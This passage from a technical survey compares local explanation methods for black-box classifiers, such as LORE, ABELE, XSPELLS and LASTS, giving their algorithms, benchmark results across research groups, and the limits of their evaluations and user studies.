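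A condition on a new feature is an oblique condition on the original ones. ILLUME makes it readable by converting it into a separate range for each original feature, holding the others at their current values. This brings back the problem of diagonal boundaries. For the applicant with an income of 800 and payments of 400, the condition "income − payments ≤ 500" becomes "income ≤ 900 and payments ≥ 300". Someone with an income of 900 and payments of 300 meets both conditions, but has 600 left over and would get the loan.

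Piaggesi and colleagues compared the methods on 18 public datasets with three kinds of boosted tree ensembles as black boxes. Robustness measures how similar an instance's explanation is to the least similar explanation among its neighbors of the same class. Faithfulness measures whether instances with similar predictions have similar explanations. Higher is better for both:

| Method | Robustness | Faithfulness |
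|---|---|---|
| ILLUME | 0.505 | 0.658 |
| ILLUME with the same weights for all instances | 0.672 | 0.626 |
| One tree on the original features | 0.439 | 0.605 |
| Anchors | 0.221 | 0.600 |
| LORE | 0.225 | 0.500 |

LORE and Anchors were equally unstable across neighbors, and a single ordinary tree was about twice as robust as either. Sharing a model between instances therefore seems to matter more for robustness than ILLUME's neural network does. LORE was also last on faithfulness. That measure has a weakness, because an accurate method should give different explanations to two applicants who have the same probability of denial for different reasons, one because of income and the other because of debts.

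### Results that recur across groups

Nearly every new method wins the comparison that its inventors designed. LORE_sa, EXPLAN, LUX, BARBE, ILLUME and RaMiCo all came first on their inventors' main measures. This can happen without any dishonesty, because inventors tend to measure the quality they set out to improve and know best how to configure their own method. Coming first in such a test is therefore weak evidence that a method is better than the others.

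Results can depend heavily on who runs the test, as EXPLAN shows. In its inventors' experiments, its rules were more consistent over repeated runs than LORE's, with average similarities of 0.83 and 0.78. In the LUX paper's detailed results, LORE's rules were more consistent by a much larger margin, with 0.57 to EXPLAN's 0.37. The LUX paper used different datasets, many with more features, which could account for some of the change.

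A comparison between two rivals is more trustworthy if neither belongs to the people running the test. For LORE and Anchors there are several:

| Measure | LORE's inventors | Rasouli and Yu | Bobek and Nalepa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency over repeated runs | LORE ahead in 6 of 6 cases | Anchors ahead in 6 of 9 | Anchors ahead in 33 of 46 |
| Length of the rules | About equal | LORE shorter | Anchors shorter |

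Tests by other groups did not reproduce the advantage across repeated runs that LORE's inventors reported in 2018. Even on the German data with a neural network, where the inventors had found LORE clearly ahead, Rasouli and Yu found 0.78 for LORE and 0.88 for Anchors. Both outside groups cite the original LORE, so their results do not count against LORE_sa. The findings on rule length conflict so much that they probably depend more on the datasets and settings than on the methods.

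Other results are more consistent. Separate groups confirm that LORE's tree usually gives the instance the right class and fits the generated records very well, but that its counterfactual instances often fail. Maaroof and colleagues found a c-hit of 0.43 to 0.45, even lower than in the 2018 paper, and Gagliardi and colleagues also found frequent failures.

LORE also seems to work best with few features. In the known-answer tests, LORE_sa lost its lead above 16 features. In the LUX experiments, the original LORE became less consistent and produced more phantom branches as the number of features grew. With more features, the genetic search has to cover a much larger space with the same 1,000 records, and the tree has more irrelevant features that can separate those records by chance.

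## Versions for images, text and time series

LORE needs features that mean something individually, such as age or income, and it works best with few of them. An image, a text or a recorded heartbeat can have hundreds or thousands of features, hardly any of which mean much alone. LORE's inventors and their collaborators have dealt with this in two ways. LORE_sa reduces an image or a text to a list of parts that are either present or absent. The related systems ABELE (for images), XSPELLS (for short texts) and LASTS (for time series) use a neural network to compress the input into a short list of numbers, then vary those numbers to generate neighbors.

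### Pixels, words and readings as conditions

A grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels. If LORE treated each one as a feature, its factual rule for a handwritten digit might be "if pixel 401 ≤ 120 and pixel 218 > 30, then nine". A reader could not learn from this rule what makes the digit a nine. The rule might also stop applying if the digit were two pixels further left. A counterfactual rule would be no better, because changing one or two pixels almost never changes what a person sees.

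LORE's mutation draws each feature separately, so it would also fill the neighborhood with digits covered in random specks, unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

Texts have a similar problem. A vocabulary may contain 5,000 words, but a tweet uses only ten or twenty, so random changes mostly insert unrelated words. In a time series, a sequence of measurements at regular intervals, the position of a reading is somewhat arbitrary. The 57th reading of a heartbeat falls on a different part of the beat if the recording starts slightly later. Spinnato, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Any Time Series Classifier with a Subsequence-based Explainer*, add that changing a single reading usually doesn't affect a time series classifier's output, so altering readings one at a time reveals little.

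### Patches and words that are present or absent

LORE_sa prepares images and texts as LIME does. It divides an image into patches of adjoining, similar pixels, called superpixels, and represents the image as a list with a 1 for each patch that is present and a 0 for each that is missing. For a text, the list has one entry per word. The rest of the method works as it does for loan applicants, except that the genetic algorithm creates neighbors by blanking out patches or deleting words.

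Guidotti and colleagues demonstrate this on two images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a random forest as the black box. LORE_sa explains the classification of one image as a nine by the presence of three patches. One of its counterfactual rules states that the forest would classify the image as a four if one of those patches were blank. For text, they use a post from an online discussion group that a neural network classifies as being about atheism. The factual rule requires several words to occur together, and the counterfactual rules assign the post to a group on Christianity if certain words are missing.

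LIME's explanation of the same post gives weight to "edu" and "com", which are probably fragments of email addresses. The network may therefore have learned where members of each group tend to write from. Explanations that use words from the input are good at exposing such flaws.

The instance contains every patch or word used to build its neighbors, so a neighbor can differ from it only by lacking some of them. A counterfactual rule can therefore show that removing a patch turns a nine into a four, but not that adding a stroke turns a four into a nine. For a text, it cannot introduce a word that the writer didn't use. Guidotti and colleagues also acknowledge that the altered inputs may be unrealistic. A digit with a hole in it, or a sentence without its verb, may be as unlike the black box's training data as a digit covered in specks.

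### Compressing the input

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, and the decoder approximately rebuilds the input from that list. Training reduces the difference between the original and the reconstruction, so the list must retain the information most useful for rebuilding the input. The space of all such lists is the latent space, and each number in a list is a latent feature. For handwritten digits, one latent feature might correspond roughly to slant and another to thickness, but training does not ensure that latent features have meanings a person could name.

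Nearby points in the latent space usually decode to similar inputs, so a small move there may tilt a digit, whereas changing raw pixels would add specks. However, some regions of an ordinary autoencoder's latent space can still decode to nonsense. An adversarial autoencoder counters this by adding a third network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish encoded inputs from random draws from a chosen distribution, such as the normal distribution. Training also pushes the encoder to make the two hard to tell apart, so the encoded inputs come to follow that distribution. A variational autoencoder serves the same purpose without a discriminator. Its encoder produces a mean and a standard deviation for each latent feature, and training penalizes departures from the normal distribution.

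Encoding an image in the latent space turns it into a short row of numbers, which LORE can treat as tabular data. The black box only accepts images, so the decoder must turn every neighbor back into an image before the black box can classify it.

### ABELE for images

ABELE (Adversarial Black box Explainer generating Latent Exemplars) was the first of the three systems. As Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020), in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*, describe it, the method works as follows:

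1. Encode the image with an adversarial autoencoder. ABELE uses 4 latent features for MNIST digits, 8 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and 16 for CIFAR-10, a set of small color photos of animals and vehicles.
2. Run LORE's genetic algorithm in the latent space to find neighbors with the same class and neighbors with other classes.
3. Discard the points that the discriminator considers unrealistic, decode the rest and query the black box about the resulting images.
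4. Fit a decision tree to the latent points and extract a factual rule and counterfactual rules, as in LORE.
5. Draw random latent points that satisfy these rules and decode them. Points under the factual rule become exemplars, images that should get the same class. Points under the counterfactual rules become counter-exemplars, which should get another.
6. Compare the original image x with the exemplars to produce a saliency map, a picture that marks the important areas.

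The value of the map at pixel i is

s[i] = median over all exemplars h of (x[i] − h[i])

The user sees the exemplars, the counter-exemplars and the map, but not the rules, because a rule such as "latent feature 3 > 0.8" would mean nothing to them. ABELE therefore lacks the readable thresholds that distinguish LORE from LIME and has to convey them through pictures. The counterfactual rule is still minimal in its number of failed conditions, but this means less for images because changing a single latent feature can alter every pixel.

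The pictures can still be informative. For a neural network that classifies digits, one exemplar of a nine looks almost like a four, but its loop is closed at the top. In a counter-exemplar, the loop has a gap there, and the network classifies the image as a four. Similarly, a boot without a clearly defined neck is classified as a sneaker. ABELE can also generate the images between the original and a counter-exemplar, so the user can watch one digit turn into another.

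In the published steps, the black box classifies the neighbors used to train the tree but not the new images drawn in step 5. A counter-exemplar could therefore leave the black box's decision unchanged, as LORE's counterfactual instances often do. Querying the black box once for each new image would show whether the decision changes.

The saliency map compares the original with exemplars that all have, or should have, the same class, so it doesn't test what happens when the areas where they match change. Guidotti and colleagues nevertheless interpret those areas as parts that have to stay unchanged to keep the class. Using the median difference also hides variation among the exemplars. If 60% of them match the original at some pixel, the median difference there is zero, and the pixel looks essential even though the other 40% differ.

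For each dataset, Guidotti and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 8,000 of the 10,000 test images and evaluated the explanations on the other 2,000. The black boxes were a random forest and a neural network. ABELE's tree matched the random forests better than LIME's linear model on all three datasets, while LIME's model matched the neural networks slightly better. ABELE's fidelity varied less from image to image for both types of black box.

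They then measured how much the saliency map changes between similar images, relative to how different the images are. For the neural networks, the averages were (lower is better):

| Dataset | ABELE | Gradient saliency | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.380 | 0.391 | 1.475 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.451 | 0.413 | 1.618 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.575 | 0.471 | 1.919 |

Gradient saliency calculates how sensitive the network's output is to each pixel, which requires access to the network's internals. ABELE does about as well without that access and is far more stable than LIME. Adding random noise to the images gave nearly the same scores. Guidotti and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder, since autoencoders are also good at removing image noise. This could be a weakness if the black box reacts to the noise, because its decision would change while the explanation remained stable.

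In another test, they masked the pixels that each method rated least important and checked whether the black box's decision stayed the same. ABELE did best on CIFAR-10 with every mask color. On MNIST, it was among the best with gray or white masks but did poorly with black ones. MNIST digits have a black background, so a black mask erases strokes without adding anything new to the image. This arguably makes black the most natural mask color for digits, so ABELE's poor result with it weakens the case for its maps.

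### XSPELLS for short texts

Lampridis, Guidotti and Ruggieri introduced XSPELLS in 2020 in *Explaining Sentiment Classification with Synthetic Exemplars and Counter-Exemplars*, for texts such as tweets and short reviews. In the extended version, a variational autoencoder encodes the text, and XSPELLS draws 600 random points in the latent space and keeps the 200 closest to the encoded text. It decodes these points into sentences, labels the sentences with the black box and fits a decision tree to the latent points. If one class makes up less than 40% of the neighborhood, XSPELLS can add artificial points to balance the two classes. Unlike LORE and ABELE, it does not use a genetic algorithm.

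The user sees five exemplars, five counter-exemplars and the most frequent words in each group. In the inventors' example, a classifier labels "the stupid brown fox" as hate speech. The exemplars include "stupid red dog" and the counter-exemplars include "lovely brown cat", which suggests that the label depends on the adjective rather than the animal.

As in ABELE, the tree's rules refer to latent features, and XSPELLS does not show them to the user. XSPELLS also uses the rules less than ABELE does, because it does not need counterfactual rules to find counter-exemplars. The exemplars are the closest sentences that share the instance's leaf and class. A counter-exemplar can come from any other part of the tree, as long as the black box gives it a different class. Every counter-exemplar is still valid because the black box has already classified all the candidates.

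Choosing the closest counter-exemplars could produce five versions of the same sentence. XSPELLS avoids this by looking for the set S that maximizes

h(S) = (number of points among the k nearest neighbors of any member of S) − λ × (sum of the distances from the members of S to the instance)

The first term rewards counter-exemplars that represent different parts of the neighborhood, and the second penalizes distance. With k = 5, two counter-exemplars with the same five neighbors score 5 on the first term, and two with no neighbors in common score 10. The weight λ sets the trade-off between variety and distance.

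The experiments with the extended version covered five datasets: tweets with and without hate speech, movie reviews, YouTube comments, political statements and questions. Around 100 decisions were explained for each combination of dataset and black box. For the comment "check out this video on youtube", which the classifiers label as spam, LIME highlights "check" and "out". Anchors returns "out" and "youtube" for a random forest, with a precision of 100%. The XSPELLS exemplars for a neural network include "check out my black dubstep video" and an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. The invitation contains neither "check" nor "out" and suggests that the network treats self-promotion in general as spam. LIME and Anchors could not convey this because they use only words from the comment. The counter-exemplars are less helpful. One, "eminem beat eminem in the cross fire", has no obvious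 connection to the comment.

XSPELLS had much higher fidelity than LIME on every dataset, but this result is almost guaranteed. Its tree was fitted with the default settings of a standard software library, which keep splitting until every leaf contains only one class, and fidelity was measured on the same neighborhood that had trained the tree. With 200 points and at least 500 latent features, such a tree can separate the classes almost perfectly even if the latent features are unrelated to the decision. XSPELLS was slightly less stable than LIME across similar texts.

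Papers on competing methods include less flattering examples. *XPROAX* (2021) criticizes the sentences from XSPELLS as too generic, citing "lousy range only" as one that barely relates to its input. *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (2023) compares several methods on the review "i love this story". XSPELLS's exemplars include "i love something", which is vague but related. A version of ABELE adapted to text returns the same garbled sentence about classic CDs five times. In *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation* (2024), one of XSPELLS's counter-exemplars for a review of a French textbook starts with "chicken for ground deep". The inventors' own examples contain similar oddities, although rivals have an incentive to pick bad examples and a better autoencoder might have produced better sentences.

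### LASTS for time series

LASTS, the system for time series, is the only one of the three whose rules the user can read, because it fits its tree to the presence or absence of short characteristic stretches of a series. The best-known kind is the shapelet, a stretch chosen because series of one class contain something close to it and series of other classes do not. For example, a steep rise that occurs only in one kind of heartbeat would be a good shapelet.

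In the first version, described in *Explaining Any Time Series Classifier* (2020), Guidotti, Monreale and Spinnato fitted one tree in the latent space to select exemplars and counter-exemplars, as in ABELE. They then fitted a second tree to the shapelets in the decoded series, and only this tree supplied the rules that the user saw.

Spinnato and colleagues dropped the latent tree in 2023 and replaced the genetic algorithm. Their version has these steps:

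1. Encode the series with a variational autoencoder. The number of latent features starts at 2 and grows until the black box classifies enough of the reconstructed series correctly.
2. Sample 10,000 latent points around the instance, decode them and query the black box. If any of them belongs to another class, halve the sampling range and repeat. Stop when all the points have the instance's class, and keep the closest counter-exemplar found so far.
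3. Sample 500 points in a ball around that counter-exemplar, with a radius equal to its distance from the instance, then balance the classes.
4. Decode these points and label them with the black box.
5. Find the stretches that best separate the classes, and record which series contain which stretches.
6. Fit a decision tree to this table and extract the factual and counterfactual rules.

A neighborhood centered on the counter-exemplar lies at the decision boundary, with the instance at the neighborhood's edge. Laugel and colleagues had proposed the same idea for tabular data. The search takes 30,000 queries for three rounds of step 2, and would need about 200,000 for the longest searches, which took up to 20 rounds.

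By default, the 2023 version of LASTS finds its stretches with SAX, which averages the readings in short intervals and replaces each average with a letter. A heartbeat becomes a string such as "aabdc", and an algorithm looks for the most informative pieces of such strings. LASTS then draws the corresponding part of the original curve, so the user doesn't have to read the letters.

The user sees the rules, exemplars, counter-exemplars and a saliency map, which plots the difference between the decoded instance and the decoded counter-exemplar at each point in time. For a normal heartbeat in an electrocardiogram dataset, the factual rule requires two particular stretches of the signal. Under the counterfactual rule, a beat with only the first stretch is a premature ventricular contraction, a type of extra beat. The map highlights only the end of the beat, where abnormal beats dip in a V shape.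 Because the map depends on a single counter-exemplar, another run of the search could produce a different map.

A rule's conditions don't specify where in the series a stretch must occur, or how often. Spinnato and colleagues note that the method cannot yet account for repeated occurrences.

They tested LASTS on 15 datasets, with up to 50 instances from each. The black box was Rocket, one of the most accurate classifiers of time series at the time. For comparison, they ran Anchors with every reading as a separate feature and also fitted a single tree to the whole dataset. Anchors needed hours for one instance of a dataset of long series, so they could not complete it there. The factual rules had these averages on the other 14 datasets:

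| Method | Precision | Coverage | Conditions in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASTS | 0.98 | 0.42 | 2.8 |
| Anchors | 1.00 | 0.13 | 3.2 |
| One tree for the whole dataset | 0.86 | 0.31 | 3.7 |

Anchors is slightly more precise, but its conditions concern single readings, which are hard to interpret. LASTS and Anchors each had the shorter rules on seven of the 14 datasets. Spinnato and colleagues call Anchors's rules considerably longer, which is true only on average, because anchors have almost 12 conditions on one dataset of hand movements. LASTS's coverage of 0.42 is close to the maximum of about 0.5, because it is measured, like LORE's in the 2022 tests, as a share of the method's own balanced neighborhood.

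The counterfactual rules were less convincing. Their precision averaged 0.91 and their coverage 0.13 over all 15 datasets. On a dataset of coffee samples, they covered only 1% of the neighborhood, about five series, and a rule based on so few cases may not hold for new ones. LASTS compensates for this with counter-exemplars that the black box has already classified.

Spinnato and colleagues compared the new search with the old genetic one on four of the datasets. The complete new version took 14 to 52 seconds per explanation, while the old one took 116 to 127. Its trees also matched the black box's class for the instance at least as often. This improvement in accuracy seems to come from SAX, not the search. When both searches used shapelets, the genetic one was more accurate in five of the eight combinations of dataset and black box and tied in the other three. The largest gap was 0.98 to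 0.84. Nobody appears to have tried combining the genetic search with SAX, which might be slower but more accurate.

Spinnato and colleagues deleted or restored readings in order of importance and tracked the black box's accuracy. LASTS's saliency maps did about as well as SHAP's on this test. LASTS was more stable across similar series on 14 of the 15 datasets. Spinnato and colleagues also built six artificial classifiers that react only to a known pattern, and LASTS's maps had a lower median error than SHAP's on four of them.

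### Health records with several diagnoses

A patient can have several diseases at once, so a medical classifier often returns several labels. The original LORE could not handle this multi-label classification, but LORE_sa can, because a decision tree leaf can also hold several labels. In one example, a random forest assigns two disease codes to a patient from symptoms in a medical report. Under the counterfactual rules, the patient would get only one of the codes if there were no cough and either pneumonia were absent or hypertrophy (an enlarged organ) were present.

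Guidotti and colleagues took this idea from earlier work on health data. Cecilia Panigutti and three members of the group that invented LORE presented MARLENA in 2019. It starts from real patients who resemble the instance in their features or in the labels that the black box gives them. It generates artificial patients from this group's values, then fits a multi-label tree. The rule uses the original features, so a reader can understand it without a latent space.

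Doctor XAI, which Panigutti, Alan Perotti and Dino Pedreschi introduced in 2020, explains models that predict a patient's next diagnoses from a series of past visits. It uses an ontology, a hierarchical classification of diseases, to measure how similar two patients are. Two kinds of heart failure, for example, count as more similar than heart failure and a fracture. Doctor XAI selects similar real patients and alters their histories, using the ontology to decide which diagnoses belong together. A decision tree cannot take a sequence of visits as input, so the method converts each history into a single row of numbers that gives recent diagnoses more weight. The clinician sees a rule made up of readable diagnoses.

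Like an autoencoder, the ontology keeps the artificial cases plausible. Doctors wrote it and can inspect it, which is an advantage over a neural network. But few fields have a classification as detailed as the one for diseases.

### Tests with people

The papers that introduced ABELE, XSPELLS and LASTS report no tests of the explanations on people. They instead use the exemplars and counter-exemplars to train a simple classifier, which gives a new case the class of the most similar example. With only a few examples, the classifier predicted better using those from each of the three systems than using the alternatives, which for XSPELLS and LASTS were randomly selected real cases. Comparison with random cases favors the systems, because their examples are generated close to the instance being classified. The test also cannot show whether a person would notice the relevant difference between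 two pictures.

Two later papers, *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2021) and *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling* (2023), apply ABELE to a skin lesion classifier. Users see artificial lesions that should get the same diagnosis as the patient's, and others that should get a different one. In a survey of medical experts, beginners and people with no training, the explanations increased trust and confidence in the classifier. This favors ABELE only if the classifier deserves the trust, since a convincing picture could also make people more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

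In 2022, Panigutti and colleagues tested explanations of the Doctor XAI kind on doctors, nurses and healthcare assistants. The participants gave an estimate for a patient, saw the software's advice and could then revise their estimate. The weight of advice measures how far they moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A nurse who first estimates a risk of 20%, sees advice of 60% and settles on 40% has a weight of advice of 0.5. The participants gave more weight to advice that came with an explanation. Like the skin lesion survey, this shows that explanations influence people, but not whether they help people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Testing that would require measuring how accurate the final estimates were.

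### A second black box

The three latent-space systems explain the black box's decisions on the decoder's output, which can leave out features that matter to the decision. Suppose a skin lesion classifier has learned that photos containing a ruler usually show cancer. If the autoencoder's reconstructions blur the ruler away, none of the exemplars will contain one, and the explanation will attribute the decision to the lesion. LORE_sa's patches could reveal the ruler because they come from the original photo.

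The autoencoders vary greatly in how accurately they reconstruct their inputs. In ABELE's tests on CIFAR-10, the typical error per pixel was about 20 on images that the autoencoder had trained on and 45 on new ones, on a scale from 0 to 255. The first autoencoder for XSPELLS was trained on texts that did not include the ones to be explained. Its reconstructions had an average distance of about 0.95 from the originals, where 1 means that two texts share no words. It was replaced by two others, one trained on the texts to be explained and one trained on Wikipedia. The XSPELLS results with the former are therefore a best case. The XSPELLS paper compares this case to a developer debugging a classifier on known data.

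LASTS does better by this standard. The black box gave the reconstruction the same class as the original for at least 91% of the series in every dataset. In the remaining cases, the explanation starts from a series that the black box classifies differently from the original. A user of any of the three systems can check for this by encoding and decoding the instance and running the black box once on the result. If the class changes, the user has good reason to discard the explanation, but even when it stays the same, it may have a different cause in each version.

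An autoencoder also needs training data, which LORE does not require. ABELE needed thousands of images per dataset. Some of the autoencoders in LASTS had fewer than 100 training series, which they shared with the black box. If the training data lack some type of case, the decoder may be unable to produce it, and the user will then never see it as a counter-exemplar.

Fidelity scores don't detect any of these problems, because they measure only whether the tree agrees with the black box on decoded inputs. LORE's scores on its own generated records have the same weakness.

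The more recent *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation* argues against explaining one opaque model with another, and creates neighboring texts by editing words according to their context. *ShapeX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also uses shapelets to explain time series. It uses them to divide the series into segments and scores the importance of each segment, on the grounds that most other methods score single points in time. It doesn't produce rules like those of LASTS.

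*RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) combines a local explainer with a language model that can look up documents, so that clinicians can ask questions about a prediction. The explainer's output may be a rule, a set of exemplars or a list of feature weights. A conversation could make a rule much easier to understand, but the language model might misstate the rule or add reasons the explainer did not find. Developers would have to test the wording of the answers separately from the explainer's output.
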